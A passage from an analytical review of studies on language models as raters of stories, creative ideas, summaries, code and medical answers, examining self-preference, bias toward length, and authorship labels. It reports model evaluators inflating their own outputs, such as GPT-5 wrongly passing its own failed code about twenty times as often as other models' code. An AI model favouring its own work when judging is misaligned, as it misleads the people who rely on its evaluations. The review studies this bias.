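| Critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Both the readers and the human writers become more expert down the table, so the critics may have rejected GPT-4's work because of their own expertise or because they were comparing it with Pron's. The grouping of readers has a similar problem. Each dataset had its own readers and stories, and the features that predict a reader's choices depend partly on how those stories differ. None of the 101 readers was a model, so the study can't show which group model raters would join.

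A fairer test of expertise is to give expert and general readers the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes wrote the human excerpts, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the others. Twenty-eight readers with the same training as the human writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better of two excerpts without knowing who wrote them.

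The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human writers. General readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.82, and chose them in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Here both groups read the same texts, so the quality of the human writers can't explain the disagreement.

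*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same split with 131 lay judges and what seems to be the same panel of 28 experts. The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases.

When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both the experts and the general readers preferred its excerpts for quality. The estimated chance of choosing the AI's text was 58% for an expert and 70% for a general reader. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by ordinary prompting, but only 3% of those produced after the extra training. The experts probably disliked the models' usual style rather than all AI writing. A model rater that likes this style would disagree with them about most AI writing today, but perhaps not about AI writing in a different style.

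### *The New Yorker* against early chatbots

The *New Yorker* stories in the table come from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an early test of models as both writers and raters of fiction. The researchers reduced 12 published stories to one-sentence plots and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from every plot. They made the models expand their drafts to within 200 words of the original story's length, so that length couldn't decide the result.

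Ten experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers, judged the 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the fictional world was believable to the senses. Three experts read each story.

| Writer | Tests passed, according to experts |
|---|---|
| Authors in *The New Yorker* | 84.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% |

The experts agreed moderately on individual tests and more closely on how many tests a story passed (correlation of .69). When the same three models applied the tests to the stories, their agreement with the experts' majority verdicts was close to chance. The average kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was .02 for GPT-3.5, .04 for GPT-4 and −.01 for Claude.

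Kappa measures only agreement, so these low figures do not by themselves show bias, though they are often read that way. A rater would have a kappa of 0 whether it passed every story on every test or answered at random. Showing a preference for model writing would require comparing how often each rater passed the human stories and the model stories on the tests.

Newer models have done somewhat better on the same stories. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measured how closely models' rankings of the three AI stories for each plot matched the experts'. With the original instructions, the rank correlation was −.04 for GPT-4, .16 for GPT-4o, .14 for Claude 3.5 and .25 for Claude 3 Opus. It rose to .38 for GPT-4o and .49 for Claude 3.5 when the models compared each AI story with the published one. The gain is smaller than it sounds,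 because 12 plots give only 36 pairs of AI stories, and GPT-4o went from ordering about 23 correctly to 26. The rankings leave out the human stories, so they don't measure a preference for model writing either.

*CreativityPrism* (2025) reports that a newer model rater could stand in for an expert on some of the 14 tests, under a standard that is somewhat lenient towards the model. It kept only the six tests on which the experts had agreed reasonably well with each other.

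A model rater can also prefer human writing to model writing, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the film plots that Lu and colleagues collected.

### How the reference group decides the result

For the stories by 60 people and 60 models, the difference between model and human raters' preferences depends heavily on which humans did the rating. The table compares the model raters' creativity scores with those of each human group. The last column shows how much more the model raters favoured the models' stories than that group did.

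| Reference group | Model raters' difference on human stories | Difference on models' stories | Extra for models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | −0.04 | +0.61 | 0.65 |
| Trained raters | −1.17 | +1.93 | 3.10 |

The apparent bias is almost five times as large in the second row, although the model raters' scores are the same in both. The model raters scored human stories about the same as lay readers did, and models' stories somewhat higher. Compared with the trained raters, the model raters gave human stories lower scores and models' stories much higher ones.

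The possible explanations also depend on the reference group. Lay readers preferred the models' stories by 1.20 points, so setting b to about 1.5 in the earlier equation would produce the model raters' gap of 1.85 without any bonus d. The model raters would then share the lay readers' taste and exaggerate it. Their scores within each group of stories were no more spread out than the lay readers', which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, random disagreement among lay readers would have widened the spread of the lay readers' scores. The trained raters preferred human stories, and no positive b can turn that into a preference for models' stories, so with them as the reference, d must be at least 1.85.

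Ordinary readers' taste therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the model raters' gap. The remaining 0.65 points are well beyond what chance would produce with this many stories. Ordinary taste also doesn't explain the results for the longer stories that Tutone and colleagues used. Llama clearly favoured the models' stories there, while the human readers, most of them ordinary readers, barely did.

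Whether a model rater should match trained or general readers depends on its purpose. A literary magazine would want a rater that agrees with its editors, while a company producing light fiction might care more about general readers. But in the study of author styles, general readers' agreement with one another on writing quality was barely above chance (a kappa of .08, compared with .41 for trained readers), so a model rater that matched their average choice would still disagree with many of them.

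## Is the preference for model writing a preference for length and detail?

For short ideas, detail explains at least part of the preference. People often just name an idea, while language models tend to add an explanation, so a rater that rewards detail will score the models' ideas higher even if authorship doesn't affect its scores. Domanti and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as both writer and rater. GPT-4o scored its own ideas well above those of students, but once the researchers removed the explanations, it scored the students' ideas higher. But the scores from two specialised scorers changed much less, and the cuts removed content as well as length.

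### 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork

The 81 psychology students described earlier spoke their answers to the Alternate Uses Task aloud in Italian, and an experimenter transcribed the recordings. The researchers then opened 81 separate chats with GPT-4o and gave it the same instructions. GPT-4o produced 3,548 ideas, or about 44 per chat, while the students produced 1,265, or about 16 each.

An earlier paper on the same data, *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Campidelli and colleagues, 2026), explains how the researchers hid who had produced what. They merged all the ideas into one alphabetical list without authors before the two trained raters scored it. For the later study, GPT-4o scored the same list, and so did two systems built for the task:

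- OCSAI, short for Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence, is the specialised version of GPT-4o mini that did so well on the German answers.
- CLAUS, the Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring model, learned from 136,621 answers that people had scored. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not write it.

*CAP* (Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues, 2025), written by the makers of CLAUS, reports correlations of .65 to .77 between CLAUS's scores and human scores on answers it had not seen in training. CLAUS did worse on the German answers, where Saretzki and colleagues found a correlation of .46, compared with .66 for OCSAI.

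Domanti and colleagues divided the students into a less creative and a more creative half. Human raters gave the two halves average scores of 1.96 and 2.11, and GPT-4o's ideas fell between them at 1.99. GPT-4o gave the two halves 2.37 and 3.07 and its own ideas 3.49. OCSAI and CLAUS also scored GPT-4o's ideas above both halves.

Domanti and colleagues call this pattern self-preference, but the name doesn't fit CLAUS, which has no writing of its own to favour. CLAUS must have given GPT-4o's answers higher scores because of something in the answers other than a shared author.

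### Cutting the answers

To find out whether that something was detail, the researchers cut every answer to its core idea and had the three automatic raters score the ideas again. GPT-4o usually gave a short label and then explained it. One of its answers for the fork shows what the cut does:

- **Before:** "Musical instrument, struck on a glass cup can produce harmonious sounds"
- **After:** "Musical instrument"

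One student suggested using the fork "as a musical instrument". The researchers also removed the word "as" from some of the students' answers to make them comparable with GPT-4o's, so under these rules the two answers become identical.

After controlling for elaboration, GPT-4o's average score for its own ideas fell by 1.43 points, from 3.49 to 2.06. Its average scores for the students' ideas fell by only about 0.3 points, to 2.04 for the less creative half and 2.78 for the more creative half. Its own ideas now scored about the same as those of the less creative students and well below those of the more creative ones, and Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference reversed.

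### All the students, or only the better half?

Part of that reversal comes from how the researchers chose the more creative students. They divided the students again for each automatic rater, using that rater's own scores. Even if a rater scored at random, students who got high scores by luck would land in the upper half, and that half would then score above GPT-4o's average.

Domanti and colleagues defend the split by arguing that a single human average hides how good the best people are. This makes sense for testing whether GPT-4o can match creative people, but to measure whether a rater favours GPT-4o's ideas, we need to compare them with all the students' ideas.

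When students were split by human scores, the more creative half had 19.1 ideas each and the other half had 12.2, so the more creative half supplied about 60% of the ideas. Splitting by the automatic raters' scores produced different halves, so the estimates below assume that the more creative half supplied between 50% and 60%. The published figures are enough to make these estimates good ones. The last column is the average for GPT-4o's ideas minus the average for all the students' ideas.

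| Rater | Answers | GPT-4o's ideas | Students: lower half | Upper half | All students (estimate) | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.05 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 | 2.75 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Cut | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 | 2.45 | −0.4 |
| CLAUS | Full | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 | 3.03 | +0.3 |
| CLAUS | Cut | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.03 | 0.0 |
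| OCSAI | Full | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 2.66 | +0.2 |
| OCSAI | Cut | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 | 2.65 | +0.1 |

With GPT-4o as the rater, the reversal holds for the students as a whole. It doesn't depend on the estimate, because the students' average would exceed 2.06 even if the upper half had supplied only 3% of their ideas.

Of the other two raters, CLAUS no longer preferred GPT-4o's ideas, and OCSAI's preference for them shrank by roughly half. Domanti and colleagues report that OCSAI scored the more creative students slightly above GPT-4o after the cut, though the difference just missed statistical significance. That result depends on splitting the students by creativity. For OCSAI to score all the students' ideas, taken together, as high as GPT-4o's, the more creative half would have to have supplied more than 90% of them.

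### What the cuts removed

Shortening an answer can remove part of the idea as well as padding. For the shoe, GPT-4o suggested an improvised musical instrument "filled with pebbles or rice", in other words a maraca. Without that detail, the answer doesn't explain how a shoe could make music. But "Doorstop" is clear without GPT-4o's explanation that a heavy shoe can stop doors from slamming. If many answers lost details like the pebbles or rice, GPT-4o was right to lower its scores, because the shortened ideas were vaguer.

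The students' answers were probably harder to strip of detail. One student proposed tying two forks together with a rubber band to make a sort of chopsticks. That answer has no label in front, and little of the idea is left without the rubber band. Reducing GPT-4o's answers to generic nouns while leaving the students' inventive details in place would favour the students.

Length may not even be the main difference between the original answers. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* prints the complete answers of one student and one GPT-4o chat. In the English translation, the student's ideas for the fork average about 10 words and GPT-4o's about 12. One student may not be typical, and people use more words when they speak their answers than when they write them. But the clearest difference in this pair is in form, since GPT-4o's answers have a label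 and a tidy explanation while the student's are loose spoken sentences. The cut removes that form too, so GPT-4o's lower scores could also reflect the loss of familiar phrasing, which is discussed in the next section.

Domanti and colleagues report no check that the shortened answers kept the original ideas. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tested how writing style affects model raters' scores for research ideas, included such a check. Two annotators compared 320 ideas with their rewritten versions to see whether the research question, method and contribution had survived and whether the differences were mainly stylistic, and the rewrites passed. The same check on a few hundred uses for a shoe would show how often the shortened answers kept the original idea, such as using the shoe as a maraca.

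The human raters never scored the shortened answers, and they might also have found "musical instrument" less original than the full version. If their scores had fallen as much as GPT-4o's, that would show that the explanations made the ideas better and that GPT-4o was right to reward them.

### When people's scores are the compressed ones

On the full answers, at least, people scored the students' ideas 0.06 points higher than GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o preferred its own. As with the trained raters of short stories, no positive b can reverse people's preference, so GPT-4o's bonus d for its own full answers must be at least 0.7.

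But the two human raters gave nearly every idea a 2, so their scores barely distinguish between ideas. GPT-4o used the whole scale and gave no single score more than 20% of the time. Repeating the human scoring on the shortened answers might reveal little, since most would probably get a 2 again. It would be more informative to show people two ideas at a time, one from each source, and ask which is more original.

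People preferred the students' ideas largely because of a few exceptional ones. They gave a 4 or more to 13 of the students' ideas and six of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o had produced nearly three times as many ideas in total. Such ideas were about six times as common among the students' answers (1.0% compared with 0.2%).

The human scores don't rank the ordinary ideas, which make up nearly all of the list. If GPT-4o's ordinary ideas were somewhat better than the students', the human scores would hardly show it. Some of GPT-4o's lead could therefore be a real difference that the human scale was too coarse to show, though the lead of 0.7 also depends on the explanations, since it vanished without them.

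### A statistical control for length

In *"Who" Is the Best Creative Thinking Partner?*, Min Tang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores instead of changing the answers. Their experiment, as described in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025), assigned 202 university students in Germany to work with another person, Google or ChatGPT on several tasks, including finding unusual uses for a fork and for trousers. Trained judges rated the human pairs' ideas as more original than those of students who had worked with ChatGPT, but the automatic scorer, OCSAI, rated the ChatGPT group's ideas as more original.

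The researchers suspected that ChatGPT's help had made the answers longer. They measured elaboration by the number of characters and controlled for it, which in effect compares answers of equal length. Domanti and colleagues report that OCSAI's preference for the ChatGPT-assisted ideas then shrank significantly, while Dolan writes that it disappeared. Both descriptions can be true if the remaining difference was too small to be statistically significant.

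Controlling for length statistically leaves every idea intact, because the scorer sees the full answer. But it treats characters that carry a clever detail the same as characters that carry filler, so if longer answers really were more original, the adjustment would remove an advantage they deserved. That seems unlikely in this experiment, since the judges read the same long answers and preferred the human pairs' ideas.

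### Why did the preference survive in another study?

Vikram Arora and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of cut before Domanti and colleagues, but got the opposite result. They compared students' ideas with those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. According to Domanti and colleagues, OCSAI scored only the core of each model-written answer and still rated the models' ideas as more original than the students'.

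Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the comparison group. Arora and colleagues compared the models with the students as a whole. In the later study, OCSAI also scored GPT-4o's cut ideas higher than those of the students as a whole, by about 0.1 points. The studies conflict only on the more creative half of the students, or on GPT-4o's behavior as a rater, which Arora and colleagues did not test.

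The cut may also have removed less from their models' ideas. One model proposed a "Portable Zen Garden", made by filling a shoe with fine sand and adding pebbles and a toothpick rake, for relaxation on the go. After the cut, only "Portable Zen Garden" remains. That is still an unusual use for a shoe, whereas "musical instrument" is a vague category. The same rule can therefore lower one model's scores a lot and another's very little, depending on how much of the idea the label contains.

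The lead that models kept after the explanations were removed could also reflect quality. If their ideas were more original, an unbiased rater would still prefer them without the explanations. OCSAI's scores alone don't show whether the lead comes from better ideas or from a bias towards models.

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded the answers instead of cutting them and found an effect between these two. They collected ideas from seven language models and 30 people, then rewrote the models' answers in fewer words while keeping the core ideas. They scored both versions with OCSAI, CLAUS and two programs that measure how far an answer's meaning lies from the object. The models' original answers scored a median of 1.46 standard deviations above the human ones, and the reworded answers scored 0.80 above.

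So the wording accounted for a little under half of the lead. Rewording probably gives a fairer estimate for such scorers than cutting does, because a reworded answer can keep details like the rice in the shoe. GPT-4o was not one of the scorers, so only Domanti and colleagues provide evidence that its preference depends entirely on the explanations.

### Where a taste for detail could come from

OCSAI and CLAUS were trained to imitate human raters, who can also reward longer answers. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2021), 171 people listed uses for a box and a rope, and four raters scored the uses for creativity. The average human score correlated at .41 with the number of words in an answer. A scorer trained on ratings like these will probably learn to treat length as a sign of creativity.

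Among human answers, length may be a reasonable sign of creativity, since someone who has thought of a bridge for ants needs more words than someone who has thought of a comb. GPT-4o explains a common idea, such as a doorstop, as readily as an unusual one, such as a maraca, so length is a much weaker sign in its answers. That could explain why OCSAI's correlation with the human scores was .59 for the students' ideas alone but .28 for the mixed list of 4,813.

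A scorer's arithmetic alone can even produce higher scores for longer answers. Beaty and Johnson also scored the answers by semantic distance, which represents each word as a list of numbers and calculates how far the answer is from the object. Longer answers tended to get lower scores when the program combined the words in a phrase by adding their numbers (a correlation of −.25), and higher scores when it multiplied them (.47). The answers were the same, and neither version was trained on human ratings.

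None of this explains GPT-4o's behaviour directly, since nobody trained it specifically to score these tasks. But some other general-purpose models also favour extra words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested preferences for length and completeness separately, using general questions instead of creative work. In one test the longer answer contained filler, and in the other it was more complete. On a measure where 0 means no preference, a Llama model favoured the padded answers by 0.44 and two other models by 0.40 and 0.24, while Claude leaned slightly against them, at −0.12. All four nearly always preferred the more complete answer. Some models can therefore recognise useful detail and still give credit for filler.

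### Can detail explain the results for whole stories?

A preference for length and detail might explain some of the preference for models' stories, but none of the studies covered so far has tested this properly. Stripping an idea to its core works for a shoe, but it would turn a story into a plot summary. Detail is also part of what makes fiction good, so a rater that rewards a well-described kitchen in a story isn't making the same mistake as one that rewards a redundant explanation of a doorstop.

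Llama's creativity scores followed elaboration more closely than any other quality, which gives a rough idea of how much detail could contribute to the preference for model writing. The human readers recruited by Tutone and colleagues also noticed more detail in the models' stories. They scored these stories 0.37 points higher on elaboration than the human ones, the widest gap among the eleven qualities.

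On novelty, Llama's preference for the models' stories exceeded the readers' by 0.55 points. For the 0.37-point difference that readers saw in elaboration to explain this, each extra point of elaboration would have to raise the novelty score by about 1.5 points. That is a lot on a five-point scale, so the difference in detail that readers saw probably isn't the whole explanation. Llama may have seen a larger difference, but we can't tell from its elaboration scores because it gave every one of the models' stories a 5.

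Longer texts tend to get higher scores in at least one other creative task. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) measured the correlation between the length of people's or models' action plans and a rater's scores for how well developed the plans were. Three methods that made the rater reason in more steps before scoring strengthened the correlation. Some correlation is justified, since the score was meant to measure detail. The result doesn't show that length raises scores for originality.

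Length could have contributed to both the lay readers' and the model raters' preferences among the five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 models, but nobody compared stories of equal length. The test with *The New Yorker* stories kept the lengths similar, but we can't tell from its agreement figures whether there was a preference for model writing.

The drawings are a reason to doubt that wordiness is the only cause. GPT-4o was especially generous to pictures by Stable Diffusion, which have no explanation to pad, though they can vary in detail. To test this for fiction, researchers could give human and model writers the same narrow word limit and compare how model raters and human readers score the stories. They could also add filler to some of the human stories and see whether a model rater scores them higher.

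## Do model raters recognise their own writing, or only find it familiar?

Detail explains only part of why model raters favour model writing. Most research on the other causes asks a narrower question: why does a rater favour text that it wrote itself? There are three main explanations:

- recognition: the rater can tell that a text is its own and scores it higher for that reason;
- familiarity: the rater gives predictable text higher scores, and its own text is especially predictable to it;
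- uncertainty: the rater often can't tell which text is better, and some of its mistakes look like favouritism.

Familiarity could also explain a preference for other models' writing, if one model's text is predictable to another. Studies from 2026 suggest that uncertainty accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent self-preference. Their explanations for the rest differ, and few used creative work.

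### Recognising news summaries

The recognition account comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model one of its own summaries alongside one by a person or another model, and asked it in separate requests which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was by a person.

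To see whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries increased almost linearly with their ability to recognise them.

Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognising their own summaries and preferring them. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that the training didn't distort the result. But it could also mean that both depend on something else, such as how decisively a model chooses between any two summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

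Recognition was also much weaker when the models saw one summary at a time, as raters do in many studies of creative work. Only GPT-4 could still distinguish the sources to any real extent, and it rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it was.

### Predictable answers

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that model raters favour their own writing because it is familiar, rather than because they recognise it. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Eight models judged the same pairs, and for six of them the researchers could calculate the perplexity of each answer.

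Four of the six model raters favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models in a follow-up test. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the rater's own answer. Models tend to have lower perplexity on their own answers, so a rater that favours any predictable text will seem to favour its own writing.

The evidence is correlational, and predictable answers may differ from others in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. It also leaves out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity values. They would probably have the same problem with GPT-4o.

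### When is a rater right to prefer its own answer?

GPT-4's choices show how much the size of the bias depends on the way one measures it:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues use this difference of 52 percentage points as their measure of bias. Yet across all pairs, GPT-4 chose its own answer 89.9% of the time and people chose it 87.6% of the time, which would put the bias at only 2.3 points.

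Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make the distinction explicit. Self-preference is legitimate when the rater's answer really is better and illegitimate when it is worse. If w is the share of pairs in which the rater's answer is better, L is how often the rater chooses its own answer in those pairs, and I is how often it does so in the rest, then:

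**overall bias = (1 − w) × I − w × (1 − L)**

The first term is credit the rater's answers didn't earn, and the second is credit they earned but didn't get. For GPT-4, w is .876, L is .945 and I is 160 / 278, or .576. That gives .071 − .048, or about 2.3 points.

An illegitimate rate of 58% is still high, but not all of it may be favouritism. GPT-4's answers usually won, so many of the 278 losses may have been close calls that another rater would also have got wrong. To measure the favouritism, we need to know how GPT-4 would judge another model's losing answers.

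### Replacing the rater's answer with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues make this comparison. They take a question on which the rater's answer is worse than a competitor's and measure the probability that the rater votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the competitor's, and measure again. If v is the probability of a vote for the inferior answer, the preference specific to the rater's own text is:

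**excess = average of [v(own inferior answer) − v(other model's inferior answer)]**

Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for other model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% | +5 |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | +15 |
| Average | 60% | 55% | +5 |

The rater seems to favour its own answers in 60% of the cases where they are inferior. But it favours another model's inferior answers almost as often, so only 5 of those 60 percentage points are specific to its own writing.

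The test covered 54 combinations of rater and task, taken from the designs of four earlier studies. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of the vote, 19.3 points more than the 42.7% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models'.

The paper describes its best-known number, 89.6%, in two conflicting ways. According to the abstract, it is the share of self-preference covered by the results that stayed statistically significant. According to the introduction, it is the share of measured self-preference that uncertainty accounts for. The published results support the introduction, since 89.6% is the average drop across 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding four on news summaries. Of the 54 combinations, 28 still show a significant preference. Across the 50, the average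 vote for the rater's own inferior answers is about 39%, and the average excess is about 5 points.

A rater that guessed at random would choose its own inferior answers 50% of the time, so the 39% does not measure favouritism alone. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that nine tenths of all favouritism is an illusion.

The substitute answers also came from models. If a rater favours all model writing, it votes more often for both inferior answers, and the subtraction removes the effect. The test therefore provides little evidence about the preference for model writing found in the studies of stories. Uncertainty also explains that preference poorly, because a rater that was guessing would favour neither human nor model stories, whereas model raters gave the models' stories a large lead in the study with 60 people and 60 models.

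The four combinations on news summaries repeat the original recognition study with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 49% and 47% of the vote in the two collections, but gave other models' inferior summaries 67% and 70%. This is the opposite of self-preference, though the comparison may not be fair. The other models were newer, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and their summaries might have been better than GPT-4's even though both were judged inferior. GPT-5, rather than a human panel, made that judgement.

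### Comparing equally predictable text

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a self-preference that uncertainty can't easily explain. Twelve models checked whether outputs met yes-or-no criteria. In one task, the criterion was whether a computer program passed a particular test, which the researchers could verify by running the program. They divided how often a rater wrongly passed its own failed outputs by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

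GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed, a ratio of about 20. Its own failures may have been harder to spot, so the researchers grouped programs by how accurately all twelve models judged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the easiest group it wrongly passed none of its own failures. Other raters varied widely, and Qwen 3 235B was slightly harsher on its own code than on unrelated models' code.

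Pombal and colleagues also tested familiarity and recognition with nine open-weight models. They sorted outputs into quarters by perplexity and asked each rater whether it had written each text. The table shows the self-preference ratio for the most predictable quarter, then for the rater's own text, split by whether the rater said it had written it.

| Task | Most predictable quarter | Own text, claimed | Own text, not claimed |
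|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical chat | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

For code, raters favoured their own work even among the most predictable quarter of outputs, so familiarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. On the other two tasks, they showed little or no preference for their own work in that quarter. The quarter is broad, though, and a rater's own outputs could still have been the most predictable in it. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the raters' own outputs to give reliable results.

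The last two columns seem to support recognition, especially for code. But a rater may be more likely to label a program as its own when it judges that the program works. If so, mistaken confidence in the code would lead it both to pass the code and to label it as its own, without recognising it.

### Eight models rank medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Every model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

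**rank bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model**

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and the smaller Qwen model had the smallest, at 0.32.

Ranks remove the effect of a rater's general generosity. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It was a strict marker that favoured its own work, and average scores alone would have hidden that bias. The quality of its answers can't explain the bias, because every model ranked the same answers.

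In a test on 200 of the questions, the researchers told the raters which model had written each answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. They see this as evidence that the raters respond to features such as style or reasoning, not to the author's identity. That is plausible, but revealing the names would also have made no difference to a rater that already recognised its own answers.

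A model may also favour its own answers because it agrees with them. A model that judges a certain drug to be the best treatment will recommend it and then give high marks to answers that do the same. It can do this without recognising its own answer or finding the wording predictable. The same could happen with fiction, since a model that tends to write hopeful endings may also judge them to be better. Roytburg and colleagues tried to control for agreement by using only substitute answers that contained the same mistake as the rater's own, and found similar results, though with more uncertainty.

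Ansari and colleagues published before physicians had finished a planned review, so we can't tell whether a model's ranking of its own answers or the other models' ranking of them is closer to expert opinion.

### Telling raters that a text is their own

Authorship labels can separate the effect of believed authorship from the effect of the text itself. In a small test, Panickssery and colleagues attached true or false labels to the two summaries being compared. In one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own. In the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

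Chae and colleagues ran a larger test on their sets of story ingredients, for which raters had shown no average self-preference when the sets were unlabelled. For each of the ten raters, they chose 40 pairs, each matching one of the rater's own sets with another model's set that the rater had scored nearly the same. They showed the rater each set alone, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

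Raters scored the same set 0.43 points higher, on a seven-point scale, when it was labelled as their own. For originality, the difference was 0.53. All ten raters gave higher scores under the "own" label, and the set's actual source had no measurable effect. GPT-5.5 gave its usual scores to sets labelled as its own but took off 0.34 points when the label named another model. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to sets labelled as its own and hardly changed its scores for those labelled as another model's.

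Familiarity can't explain these differences, because the content was identical. But the experiment doesn't show that models recognise their own work when they aren't told who made it. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a set with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, so the sets contained clues to their source. The raters showed no sign of using those clues to favour their own sets.

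Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the rater's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The effect was smaller than for story ingredients.

### Telling raters that a text is by AI

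Model raters can also be biased against writing labelled "AI". In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and models then chose which version better matched the named style, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In a second study, 14 models compared versions written by all 14 with Queneau's.

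The table shows how often each group chose the AI version:

| Raters | AI writers | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models | The same 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and those of the first group of models by 34.3. Changing the labels to "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", or describing the writer as "an award-winning AI", also shifted the models' choices, so Queneau's fame wasn't the only cause.

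The labels even affected how models applied a simple rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contains nine. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labelled AI and 64% when it was labelled human. People chose it less often under the false human label, down from 39% to 18%.

### How can a rater like model writing but dislike the label?

The science-fiction exercise shows both effects on one text. GPT-4 moved the bus story into space in a straightforward way, while Queneau filled his version with invented alien words. Models chose GPT-4's version 79% of the time without labels, 46% with correct labels, and 85% with swapped labels.

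The models' explanations changed too. Without labels, one rater complained that Queneau's version read like a parody of the genre. With correct labels, another dismissed GPT-4's version as "sci-fi window dressing". These explanations may be justifications rather than the real reasons for the choice, but they suggest that models can treat the same plainness as skill in a human and as a lack of imagination in a machine.

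There is no contradiction if a rater responds separately to the text and to the label. In the earlier equation, the bonus d for model writing would have two parts:

**d = effect of the text + effect of the label**

Familiar phrasing, tidy structure or anything else the rater likes can raise a text's score, even if the rater doesn't know who wrote it. An "AI" label adds associations from training data, in which people often describe machine writing as formulaic. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed this prejudice from people. In their second study, correct labels reduced the choice of AI versions by 14.6 points, which more than cancelled the small preference models showed for them without labels.

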